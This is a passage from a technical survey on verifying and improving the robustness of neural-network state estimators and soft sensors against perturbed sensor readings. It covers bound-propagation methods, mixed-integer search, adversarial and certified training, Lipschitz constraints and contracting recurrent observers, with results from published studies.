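**Intervals.** The simplest method follows a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. Each sensor value starts as an interval from ε below the reading to ε above it. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, the midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of the intervals become

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry made positive. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. Gowal and colleagues point out that all this costs about as much as running the network twice.

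The result is always valid but often loose, because the method forgets that two neurons may depend on the same reading. Consider a network with two neurons and the output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h+3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h+1),$$

where an attacker can set $h$ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The first neuron's output lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second's between 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the intervals gives a range from 1 to 3. To reach 3, however, $h$ would have to be 0.5 in the first neuron and −0.5 in the second.

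**Linear relaxation** keeps track of the shared dependence. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN. It bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines that hold for every input the neuron could receive. It then substitutes these lines into one another, working back from the network's output to the sensor readings, until the output is bounded above and below by linear functions of the readings. The extreme values of a linear function within a budget are easy to compute, as they were for the cart's linear estimators.

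In the example, both neurons receive only positive inputs, so each outputs its input unchanged and its upper and lower lines coincide. The output is $(h+3) - (h+1)$. The $h$ terms cancel, so the linear bounds give exactly 2, the true value for every permitted $h$.

CROWN loses precision when a neuron could be either on or off. If its input $q$ can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through zero:

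$$\alpha q \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(q) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(q-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$, and to 0 otherwise. Widening the range of $h$ in the example to between −4 and 4 leaves both neurons undecided, and the methods then give different answers:

| Method | Output range for $h$ between −0.5 and 0.5 | Output range for $h$ between −4 and 4 |
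|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 to 3 | −5 to 7 |
| CROWN | exactly 2 | −1 to 3 |
| Exact search | exactly 2 | 0 to 2 |

Newer tools adjust $\alpha$ for each neuron, which in this case narrows CROWN's range to between −0.63 and 2.63. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. It also works with the smooth functions that LSTMs and GRUs use in their gates.

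**Exact search.** A network of ReLUs is linear once it is known which neurons are on, so a program can find the true worst case by considering the possible combinations. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided neuron a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1. The neuron's output $z$ then has to satisfy

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge q, \quad z \le u\,s, \quad z \le q - l\,(1-s).$$

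These conditions force $z = q$ when $s = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $s = 0$. A standard mixed-integer solver searches over the switches and the readings together. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each undecided neuron.

When the attack budget is small, most neurons stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so they need no binary switch variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick, loose intervals, then compute tighter ones only for neurons that could still be either on or off. This let them verify some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, they found a successful attack on 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

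The best current tools combine the second and third methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They split the problem in two at an undecided neuron, compute linear bounds for each half, and split again only where the bounds are still too loose. In the example, one split at the second neuron is enough. If that neuron is on, $h$ is at least −1, so the first neuron is also on and the output is 2. If the second neuron is off, $h$ is between −4 and −1, so the output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h+3)$, ranges from 0 to 2.

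All three methods bound the network's output. Bounding the error also requires the true state. If the output lies between $\ell$ and $u$ and the true value is $x$, the error is at most the larger of $|\ell - x|$ and $|u - x|$.

### The fuel-injection study

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, gave an early demonstration on a sensor time series. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, they trained a network to estimate how much fuel an engine had injected during a short interval, which is a single quantity and not a full state. The network's input is a run of readings from one sensor and a single reading from a second sensor, whose value hardly changes during the interval. The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs because it has to fit in an engine controller.

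The budget was based on noise observed in the sensors. With all values scaled to between 0 and 1, each reading from the first sensor could change by up to 1%, and the reading from the second by up to 0.1%. The aim was a specification for the network that would hold under any noise of that size, although no attack on a fuel sensor was expected.

Wong and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on another 1,000. For each test example, they measured the relative error on unaltered readings, the average error over 1,000 random draws of noise, and the error after a ten-step PGD attack. They also computed the exact worst-case error with the mixed-integer method and a looser upper bound with a linear relaxation. Each percentage below is a mean over the test examples.

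| How they trained the network | Unaltered readings | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case | Looser bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise added to the examples | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| On the bound | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| On the bound, for large quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

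The ordinary network's exact worst-case error was nearly seven times its error on unaltered readings. Random noise raised the error by only about two percentage points, so a test with noise alone would have suggested that the network was safe. PGD came close to the exact worst case on this small network, but confirming this required the exact search, which took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 examples.

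The worst-case figures are also means, so they do not bound the error on any single example. The ordinary network's exact worst-case relative error averaged 125% for the smallest fifth of the range of fuel quantities and 15% for the largest fifth. Part of this difference arises because relative error divides by the true quantity, which magnifies errors on small quantities.

**Training on the bound.** Ordinary training minimises the squared error on the readings as recorded. Wong and colleagues instead computed a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$ on the network's output for every training example, and minimised

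$$\max\big((\ell - x)^2,\ (u - x)^2\big),$$

where $x$ is the true fuel quantity. This is an upper limit on the squared error under any permitted change. The limits depend on the weights through steps that have gradients, so the optimiser can adjust the weights to bring both limits closer to the truth.

The exact worst case fell from 45.63% to 16.51%. The looser bound fell to 16.84%, which is 0.33 percentage points above the exact value, compared with more than four points for the ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained image classifiers on interval bounds, which are loose for most networks but became tight for theirs. Training a network on a bound that is quick to compute can therefore make the network easier to verify with that bound.

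However, the error on unaltered readings rose from 6.61% to 10.78%, and from 2.53% to 6.76% in the largest fifth of the range. The worst case rarely or never occurs in an engine, so this would be a bad trade-off for most uses.

Wong and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by protecting only the quantities that mattered most, those between 60% and 100% of the maximum. They minimised 0.8 times the ordinary error over all examples plus 0.2 times the worst-case bound for examples in that range. For those quantities, the network's mean error on unaltered readings was about 3% and its worst-case error was at most 10.69%, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the ordinary network. For the smallest fifth of quantities, the exact worst-case error was still 107%.

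### Longer windows and current tools

Verification becomes harder as more inputs can change. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) tested a convolutional network that estimates battery charge from five inputs over 30 time steps, in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*. For each of 100 consecutive windows, they computed a set containing every possible output and checked whether the whole set stayed within 5% of the true charge.

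All 100 windows passed when only one input could change, by up to 10% of its mean. All 100 also passed when all five inputs could change by 1%, but none passed at 2.5%. Attacks of 2.5% might still fail, because the computed set is larger than the true set of outputs. Changing only the newest time step gave the same pass rates as changing the whole window, which may mean that this network relies mainly on the latest readings. On a laptop processor, verifying a window took about 21 seconds when one input could change throughout the window and up to 92 seconds when all five could change by 5%.

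The same method proved much less for a network that estimates the remaining life of a jet engine. At most 13 windows out of 100 passed, even when only one input was changed at one time step. The network also tracked the true remaining life poorly on unaltered data, so the failures cannot all be due to the perturbations.

Tools have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them on the same problems. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition. It builds on CROWN, tunes the slopes of the lines and runs branch and bound on a graphics processor. One set of problems, from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, resembles state estimation because its three convolutional networks estimate a component's remaining life from a window of sensor readings.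 The attacker may change between 2 and 16 values by 5% to 40%.

Exact answers can still take too long to compute. While preparing another set of problems, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to have good verified bounds. With 1,000 seconds per image, it left about 5% of 60,000 images undecided, and 14% for one network.

Verified bounds can also be wrong because the verifier may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an unfinished tool had 955. Many verifiers also assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but a real processor rounds at every step, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on the actual device. An engineer can guard against both problems by leaving a margin and using a second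 tool. Running an attack can also expose a fault in the verification, if it produces an error larger than the verified bound.

### Certified error bounds for neural KKL observers

For an estimator with strictly finite memory, a bound on one window covers everything that can affect the current estimate. A neural KKL observer, which combines a fixed stable filter with a learned decoder, also depends on much older readings, so a proof that bounds its error has to show that errors do not build up over time.

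Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, provide such a proof. They train one network to convert a state into the filter contents that should go with it, and a second network, the decoder, to convert filter contents back into a state. They then use α,β-CROWN to certify three numbers over a chosen region of states:

- $\bar{R}$ is the largest amount by which the first network violates the equation that links filter contents to the system's dynamics.
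- $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the decoder.
- $E$ is the largest error after converting a state to filter contents and back.

If the filter's components decay independently and the slowest does so at rate $\lambda$, the estimation error eventually satisfies

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \frac{L\,\bar{R}}{\lambda} + E.$$

Violations of the equation push the filter contents away from their expected values, while the filter's decay pulls them back, so the gap settles at no more than $\bar{R}/\lambda$. The decoder can magnify this gap by up to $L$, and $E$ remains even when the contents are exactly right. Earlier bounds for these observers included the decoder's error relative to the true inverse map, which nobody can calculate because the true map is unknown.

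They tested the method on two simulated oscillators with two state variables each, of which the sensor measures only the first.

| Oscillator | $\bar{R}$ | $L$ | $\lambda$ | $E$ | Long-run error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Duffing | 0.000513 | 235.7 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| Van der Pol | 0.0077 | 23 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.112 |

The two bounds are similar in size but have different causes. The first network satisfied the equation much more closely for the Duffing oscillator, but the decoder's sensitivity cancelled most of that advantage.

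Those figures assume perfect readings. With sensor errors of at most $\bar{v}$, the bound gains a term proportional to $L\,\bar{v}$. For the Van der Pol oscillator, whose two variables stay within about ±2.1 and ±2.7, Berin-Costain and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.033, and the bound rose from 0.112 to 0.685. Sensor errors account for more than four fifths of the larger bound. The calculation assumes only a maximum size for the errors, so it applies to deliberate changes as well as to noise.

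False readings can push the filter contents outside the set that the guarantee covers, as in the earlier work of Niazi and colleagues. The guarantee would be complete only if the decoder's Lipschitz constant held over a somewhat larger set. α,β-CROWN works on boxes, so its certified value may already cover some of the extra space, but the definition does not require this.

The guarantee also needs an exact model of a system without control inputs, and the state must remain in the certified region. The certified figures describe the error after the observer has settled, not the larger errors that can occur just after it starts. So far, the method has worked only on systems with two state variables.

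*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves stability for systems whose model is uncertain by finding a function of the estimation error that must keep decreasing while the error is large. This requires solving a matrix inequality, which the paper describes as extremely challenging for large networks.

### What a sound test needs

A budget should be stated in physical units for each sensor. Networks usually receive scaled inputs, so a budget of 0.1 could mean 20 cm for a position that varies by about 2 m and something different for a motor current. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* converts its altered inputs back to physical values and checks that each lies within the plant's operating range. This check is a useful minimum, but a value within that range can still be impossible a tenth of a second after the previous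 reading. The fuel-injection study used a better basis for its budget, the noise that the sensors actually produced.

How the attacker can change the measurements also matters. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tests attacks on networks that identify people and their activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. The attacks succeeded much less often when the changes had to vary across time, frequency and antennas in a physically realistic way. Those constraints suit an attacker who has to transmit a false signal, but they would understate the risk from one who could alter the data on its way to the computer.

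The attack must also target the whole system, including any defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Suppose an engineer rounds each of the cart's readings to the nearest 5 cm before passing it to the estimator. A tiny change to a reading usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then can't tell which way to change the reading, and the estimator looks immune. But an attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient can push a reading from 2.00 m to 2.03 m, which the system rounds to 2.05 m, increasing the change from 3 cm to 5 cm.

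Carlini and colleagues list several checks that would expose such a failure. PGD should do at least as well as the one-step attack, and an attack designed for the defence should do better than any other. With a large enough budget, attacks should always succeed, which for a state estimator means producing very large errors. They also recommend trying random noise and changes computed on other networks. If either causes larger errors than PGD, the gradient is probably misleading.

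For an estimator that runs continuously, an attack must change the measurements consistently from one window to the next. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) includes this rule in its definition of an attack. An attack that breaks the rule gives no valid lower bound on the average error over a run. A verified upper bound computed separately for each window remains valid for a stream, but it may greatly overestimate the average error. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) derives separate guarantees for attackers who can alter each item only once and for those who can alter it again in every window, so a test report should specify which kind of attacker it assumes.

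Error under attack should be reported together with error on unaltered readings, because an estimator that always returned a velocity of zero would be unaffected by any perturbation but useless. Error also has to be measured against the true state, since a bound on how far a perturbation moves the output does not limit the error if the output was already wrong, as with the jet-engine network.

An average over all test windows does not show where an estimator fails. The fuel-injection results differed about eightfold between the smallest and largest quantities, and the protected network was robust in only part of the range. For a vehicle, a useful report would group the states by speed, turn rate and distance from obstacles. For each group, it would give the error on unaltered readings, the largest error found by attack and the verified bound. It should use absolute errors where the true value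 can be close to zero. Rare groups need enough test windows, because a sample of ordinary driving might contain hardly any emergency braking. Even then, the verified bounds cover only changes to the windows in the test. Certifying a whole region of states, as Berin-Costain and colleagues do, removes that restriction, but so far only for very small systems.

Estimators need to be tested on ordinary sensor faults as well as worst-case attacks, because faults can be much larger than the changes the attacker is allowed to make. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) provides a benchmark with ten kinds of sensor failure, from slow drift to complete loss of signal, across nine datasets from six fields. Model rankings changed substantially between fields, so a good result on batteries, for example, is little evidence that the same design would cope with failing sensors on a vehicle.

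## Training and designing estimators to be less sensitive

Some error under attack is unavoidable. Engineers can reduce the rest by changing the training examples, the training objective or the network's structure, but this usually makes the estimator somewhat less accurate on unaltered readings.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the squared error on each recorded window. Adversarial training minimises the squared error after the most harmful permitted change to that window:

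$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|F_\theta(w_i+\delta_i) - x_i\big\|^2.$$

For a neural network, the training program approximates the inner maximum by running an attack such as PGD on each batch of windows, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered windows. It must repeat the attack for every batch because the most harmful changes depend on the current weights. With ten PGD steps per batch, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as usual.

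Adding random noise to the training windows is much cheaper, but it has a different effect. Take a linear estimator with weights $l$ that makes an error $e$ on some window. The attacker's best change raises the squared error to the first expression below, while independent noise of variance $s^2$ on every reading raises it, on average, to the second:

$$\big(|e| + \varepsilon\|l\|_1\big)^2, \qquad e^2 + s^2\|l\|_2^2.$$

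Adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, $\|l\|_1$, while noise penalises the sum of their squares, $\|l\|_2^2$.

Suppose an engineer trains a linear velocity estimator on perfect windows of eleven readings from the coasting cart. Many formulas fit these windows exactly. If the engineer adds a little random noise, training settles very close to the least-squares formula, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Adversarial training instead settles on the last reading minus the first, which has the smallest sum of absolute weights. As shown earlier, this endpoint formula is less sensitive to an attack than least squares but more sensitive to noise. Both kinds of training also remove the leftover weights that ordinary training on perfect windows leaves unchanged. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) similarly proves that,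 for linear models with more weights than training examples, adversarial training finds the exact fit with the smallest weights as long as the attack budget is below a threshold.

Above the threshold, adversarial training reduces accuracy. Suppose every cart in the training data rolls at 0.05 m/s in one direction or the other. An attack can make the endpoint formula wrong by 0.1 m/s, but a formula that always returns zero is never wrong by more than 0.05 m/s. Adversarial training would therefore lead to the formula that always returns zero, which is useless as an estimator. It can make a network useless in the same way when the attack budget is large compared with the quantity being estimated.

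Linear estimators do not need PGD because their adversarial training problem is convex, as *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows, so every local minimum is also global. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) solves this problem through a series of regressions with a penalty on squared weights. Neural networks cannot be trained this way, and if PGD misses the worst measurement change during training, the network is not trained to resist it. Certified training, which Wong and colleagues used for fuel injection, avoids this by minimising an upper bound on the error.

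### An observer trained against a learned attacker

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Gupta and Yang, 2018) describes an early attempt to train an estimator together with its attacker. The simulated system is a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. Each reading has five numbers: the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and its angular velocity. One network is the attacker and can change only the sine. A second network, the observer, receives the altered reading and passes a corrected version to a fixed controller.

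Both networks are trained by trial and error, the observer to raise a score and the attacker to lower it. Each time step adds 0.08 minus the absolute value of the sine to the score. A trial ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the pendulum leans by more than 0.2 radians, so a perfect trial scores 80.

The attacker's smallest budget was twice the sine's normal standard deviation, or about 0.016. With no observer in place, it had little effect for roughly 1,900 trials and then learned to make the controller fail. When the observer trained as well, either in turns with the attacker or at the same time, the score usually returned to nearly 80 for small budgets. For large ones the method failed. (Gupta and Yang tried budgets of up to eight standard deviations.)

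The score measures how well the pendulum stays balanced, which gives little information about estimation error because, as Gupta and Yang point out, the observer does not have to recover the true state, only one that leads the controller to the same action. The attacker also did not change the other four numbers. One of these, the cosine, limits what the sine can be, since their squares add up to one, but near the upright position it barely changes with the angle and does not show which way the pendulum leans.

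### Adversarial training of a soft sensor

Guo and colleagues' study of silicon crystal growth included a defence as well as the attack described earlier. They altered all 10,000 training examples with their momentum attack, computed on the surrogate network, and compared two ways of training on the altered examples.

The first method was ordinary adversarial training. The second, which Guo and colleagues call domain-adaptive training, splits the soft sensor into a feature extractor, which turns the eight inputs into 32 intermediate numbers, and a predictor, which turns those numbers into an estimate. A third network is trained to detect from the intermediate numbers whether the inputs were altered. The extractor is trained to keep the estimate accurate on both altered and unaltered inputs and to make the third network fail. If this succeeds, the predictor receives similar numbers whether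 or not the inputs were altered. By the end of training, the third network did no better than guessing.

They then measured the mean absolute error on test inputs altered by four attacks. All figures are in thousandths.

| Test inputs | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Domain-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Momentum attack (also used in training) | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
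| Similar attack without momentum | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| The 2022 attack | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| A fourth attack, RNAA | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled the error on unaltered inputs and left the network more accurate on inputs altered by the momentum attack than on unaltered ones. Because an attacker can leave the inputs alone, this network's worst-case error must average at least 3.4, which is more than the undefended network's error under the momentum attack. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, probably because the altered examples were computed once, on another network, so the soft sensor could learn to undo one particular pattern of changes. In the min-max problem, the attacker would have responded to each new set of weights.

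Domain-adaptive training looks much better in the table and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered inputs, but it made almost no difference against RNAA. The attacks came from a surrogate model, so the table does not show what an attacker could do with the defended network's own gradients. Until someone tests that, the result is best read as evidence of resistance to a few known attacks on one industrial process.

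Neither this soft sensor nor Gupta and Yang's observer takes a window of measurements as input. An estimator that does would need adversarial training on whole runs, with each reading changed once and the same changed value used in every window that contains it. Attacking each window separately would train the estimator to resist inconsistent changes to the same reading, which no real attacker can make, and this extra protection would probably reduce accuracy.

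### Physical laws instead of attacks

Falas and colleagues train their 2026 network without attacks. It estimates the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus of a 118-bus grid from the active and reactive power entering or leaving the grid at each bus. It also returns cleaned-up versions of those power values, which the training objective uses to check the estimate against physics.

The objective has four losses. Two compare the estimated voltages and angles with the true ones. The other two apply the power-flow equations to the estimated voltages and angles, which gives the power that ought to flow at each bus, and compare this with the network's cleaned-up active and reactive power. Training also learns how much each loss should count, by minimising

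$$\sum_m \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-2s_m}\,\mathcal{L}_m + s_m\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is one of the losses and $s_m$ is a trainable number. Raising $s_m$ reduces the weight on that loss but adds to the total, so training cannot simply ignore a loss it finds hard. Left alone, the weight $e^{-2s_m}$ settles at $1/\mathcal{L}_m$, which gives small losses large weights. An additional penalty discourages the physics losses from counting for less than the data losses overall. The physics losses dominated for about the first 20 passes through the data, and their combined weight later settled at about 0.38 of the data losses' weight.

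The attacker alters power values in one zone of the grid, by up to 75% at each bus, and looks for the false grid state that differs most from the true one. The false readings must nearly satisfy the power-flow equations, keep voltages within 5% of nominal, and preserve the zone's total power and its exchange with the rest of the grid. In a stricter version, the small mismatches between the readings and the equations must also resemble those in the original data, so that a residual check does not detect the attack.

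Falas and colleagues tested three zones, using about 3,700 altered snapshots per zone for each version of the attack. They compared their network with one whose loss weights stayed at values tuned in advance, one that used the final learned weights from the start, and their own earlier design. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over voltages, angles and zones.

| How training weights the losses | Basic attack | Stricter attack |
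|---|---|---|
| Learned during training | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
| Tuned in advance, then fixed | 0.0064 | 0.0176 |
| Final learned weights, used from the start | 0.0117 | 0.0264 |
| Earlier fixed-weight design, retrained | 0.0140 | 0.0451 |

The new network had the lowest error in every zone under both attacks. Using its final weights from the start did not work nearly as well, so the benefit seems to come from changing the balance during training.

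However, the attacks were not adapted to the network. The attacker's objective contains only the grid's state, so the search finds the most distorted state rather than the readings that most disturb this estimator. An attacker with the network's weights could search the same permitted changes for a larger estimation error. The table also compares the network only with other physics-informed alternatives, not with a plain or adversarially trained network, and it gives no error on unaltered readings. The experiment therefore supports this way of balancing losses more than it supports using physics as a substitute for adversarial training.

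It is also unclear why physics should help here. The network receives 236 power values and must estimate 236 voltages and angles, so the readings contain almost no redundancy. Since the false readings nearly satisfy the power-flow equations, an estimator that inverted those equations exactly would return something close to the attacker's false state. To stay near the true state, the network must rely partly on which states were common in training. This reliance could help under attack, but it could also make the network slow to recognise a genuine but unusual grid state.

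### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

A limit $\gamma$ on the network's Lipschitz constant applies to every input, including measurement windows unlike those in the training data, for which adversarial training gives no guarantee.

Multiplying the largest singular values of all the layers' weight matrices gives a valid but usually very loose upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. Tighter limits can be calculated, but the calculations become slow as the number of neurons grows. Tang (2023), in *Synthesis of Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observers using Lipschitz-Bounded Neural Networks*, builds the limit into the network using a layer that Wang and Manchester designed. Training adjusts unrestricted parameters, and a formula converts them into weight matrices that prevent the layer from increasing the distance between two inputs. A stack of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at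 most 1. Scaling by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ at the input and again at the output changes the limit to $\gamma$. Every choice of parameters satisfies this limit, so ordinary gradient descent works without further checks.

Tang applies this limit to the decoder of a neural KKL observer. His fixed filter has four components, with decay rates of 8, 4, 2 and 1. An attacker who can change the reading by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift each component by at most $\varepsilon$ divided by its decay rate, so the combined shift is at most $1.15\varepsilon$ in Euclidean norm. If the decoder can amplify a change in its input by at most a factor of 10, the estimate can move by at most $11.5\varepsilon$.

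This limits how far the estimate can move, but not its error. For example, setting the correction gain of a linear observer to zero removes the attacker's influence, but the observer then makes no use of the measurements, as Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) note in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*.

A limit that is too low stops the network from telling similar windows apart. Three-reading windows from carts moving at +0.5 and −0.5 m/s can be within 0.1 m of each other. If the engineer limits the velocity estimate to changing by 4 m/s per metre of change in the readings, the two estimates can differ by at most 0.4 m/s. At least one must be wrong by 0.3 m/s or more, even with perfect sensors and no attacker. For a linear system, a limit on total change must be at least $1/\sigma_{\min}$ for the estimator to recover every state exactly, so the systems that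 are hardest to observe need the most sensitive estimators.

Tang found this pattern in simulations of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, of which the sensor measured one. With a low limit, the network fitted even its training data poorly. Raising the limit helped at first, but beyond some point the error rose again, especially with noisy readings. As the noise level rose from 1 to 5 to 10, the best limit fell from about 100 to about 30 to about 10. The noise was random, so these limits may not be the best ones against an attacker. Tang also proves that a larger Lipschitz constant weakens the guarantee on new data, but he describes the bound as conservative and treats it as a qualitative guide. Later work by Woelk and colleagues gives an error bound for systems with control inputs. The bound requires that small changes in those inputs never cause large changes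 in the system's motion.

A single Lipschitz limit may also be stricter than necessary, because it allows the same amplification in every direction, and the direction that tolerates the least sets the limit for all of them. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) study an observer that predicts the next state with a partial model and a network for the missing part, then corrects the prediction with the latest reading. The observer's errors decay only if the network does not amplify them too much. They constrain the network with a matrix that can allow more amplification in some directions than in others.

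One paper computes several constraints before training, each with an observer gain and a proof that errors shrink. Training then learns how to blend them, and the proof holds for any blend. In the paper's simulated test, the network approximated the missing dynamics better with learned blending than with constraints fixed in advance. The paper also reports that, whatever the blend, requiring errors to shrink faster leaves the network less freedom.

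### Recurrent estimators that forget

One way to stop a recurrent estimator from carrying the effect of a false reading forward indefinitely is to make its hidden state contract. If two copies of a contracting network start with different hidden states and receive the same readings, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, work out what this guarantees. They write the network in continuous time as

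$$\dot{z} = \kappa\, g(z, y), \qquad \hat{x} = D(z),$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $D$ is the decoder and the gain $\kappa$ sets how fast the hidden state reacts. The fixed filter in a KKL observer is a special case in which $g$ is linear. Here $g$ can be nonlinear and can mix the components of the hidden state, as a GRU does.

The theory has four main assumptions:

- The system has no outside inputs, and its state stays in a bounded region.
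- The function $g$ makes hidden states contract at a rate of at least 1, so the whole network contracts at a rate of at least $\kappa$.
- The reading and its first $\ell$ time derivatives determine the state, and states that are far apart give clearly different values.
- The hidden state has at least $\ell+1$ components per sensor value, and its dynamics satisfy a rank condition that keeps the information in those derivatives separate. Andrieu and colleagues prove that almost every choice of weights satisfies the rank condition in a simple one-layer network.

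If $\kappa$ is also large enough, a decoder exists that recovers the state from the settled hidden state. When the readings contain errors $\delta$, the estimation error satisfies

$$\|\hat{x}(t)-x(t)\| \;\le\; E + C\kappa^{\ell}e^{-\kappa t}\,\Delta_0 + 2\,C L_g\,\kappa^{\ell}\,d(t).$$

The first term, $E$, is the trained decoder's own error. The second comes from starting with the wrong hidden state, where $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap, and decays as $e^{-\kappa t}$. In the third, $L_g$ measures how strongly a reading affects $g$, and $d(t)$ is the largest reading error so far after each error is multiplied by $e^{-\kappa\tau/2}$, where $\tau$ is its age in seconds. The constant $C$ depends on the system and the network.

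The bound holds for any measurement errors below a certain size, including an attacker's changes. Once an attack stops, its contribution to the bound fades. With $\kappa = 1$ per second, about 5% of it is left after six seconds.

A higher gain makes the bound worse while an attack continues, because the third term settles at $2CL_g\kappa^\ell$ times the largest reading error. Andrieu and colleagues call this the noise floor, but it is an upper limit on the long-run error of one design, unlike the floor discussed earlier, which no estimator can beat. The factor $\kappa^\ell$ arises because a fast hidden state follows the readings closely and retains little information about their derivatives. The $i$-th derivative appears in the hidden state at a scale of $1/\kappa^i$, so the decoder has to amplify it, and this also amplifies any false signal mixed in with it.

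For the coasting cart, position and its first derivative determine the state, so $\ell = 1$ and the noise floor grows in proportion to $\kappa$, as it does for the cart's two-filter observer described earlier. If $\ell = 3$, doubling $\kappa$ multiplies the noise floor by eight.

An engineer who needs the estimate to settle within a time $t_o$ therefore has little reason to raise the gain beyond roughly

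$$\kappa \approx \frac{1}{t_o}\,\log\frac{1}{L_g\,\|\delta\|_\infty}.$$

By then the starting error has fallen below the effect of the reading errors. If $L_g\|\delta\|_\infty$ is 0.01 and the estimate must settle in one second, this gives a rate of about 4.6 per second.

The theorem is more useful for showing this scaling than for providing a number for a safety case, because it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and $C$ is generally unknown. Berin-Costain and colleagues certified numerical values for their KKL observers, but only with an exact model and two state variables.

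Andrieu and colleagues used a simulated oscillator to test the effect of the gain $\kappa$. The network received one of the oscillator's two moving variables and estimated a constant parameter that controls the oscillation's size, a problem with $\ell = 3$. They trained 144 models with six gains from 0.5 to 20 and eight decoder widths. At every width, the long-run error fell as $\kappa$ rose to about 2, then increased. Wider decoders reduced the error, which fits the theory's prediction that a higher gain makes the decoder steeper and harder to learn. Higher gains also made the estimate settle faster, as expected.

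Their second experiment used a real service robot, driven 27 km in four buildings. Wheel encoders and inertial sensors drift, so a network learned to correct them, with lidar positions as the training target. The contracting version resembles a GRU but has a built-in decay term and capped weight matrices. In a building absent from training, it was more accurate than an ordinary GRU and varied less between training runs. The ordinary GRU had also learned to contract, since copies with different hidden states converged in all 20 trials. Training on ordinary data may therefore often produce a network that forgets, even without a constraint that forces it to.

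Both experiments measured accuracy and convergence without adversarial perturbations, so how much contraction helps against a deliberate attack is still untested. In the robot, forgetting a false reading does not remove all of its effects. The robot's software adds up the corrected movements to get a position, so an error caused by the reading stays in the position after the hidden state has recovered.

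## How false estimates cause unsafe motion, and filters that prevent it

An attack on an estimator does physical damage through the controller that uses the estimate. The controller moves the system, which changes the next readings, and those readings go back into the estimator. In this closed loop, a small lasting error can do more harm than a large brief one.

### Steering by a false estimate

Take a cart whose motor sets its speed directly. If each step lasts $T$ seconds and the controller drives the cart towards a target position $r$, then

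$$x_{t+1} = x_t + T u_t, \qquad u_t = k\,(r - \hat{x}_t),$$

where $k$ sets how hard the controller corrects. Suppose an attack makes every estimate wrong by the same amount $e$, so that $\hat{x}_t = x_t + e$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

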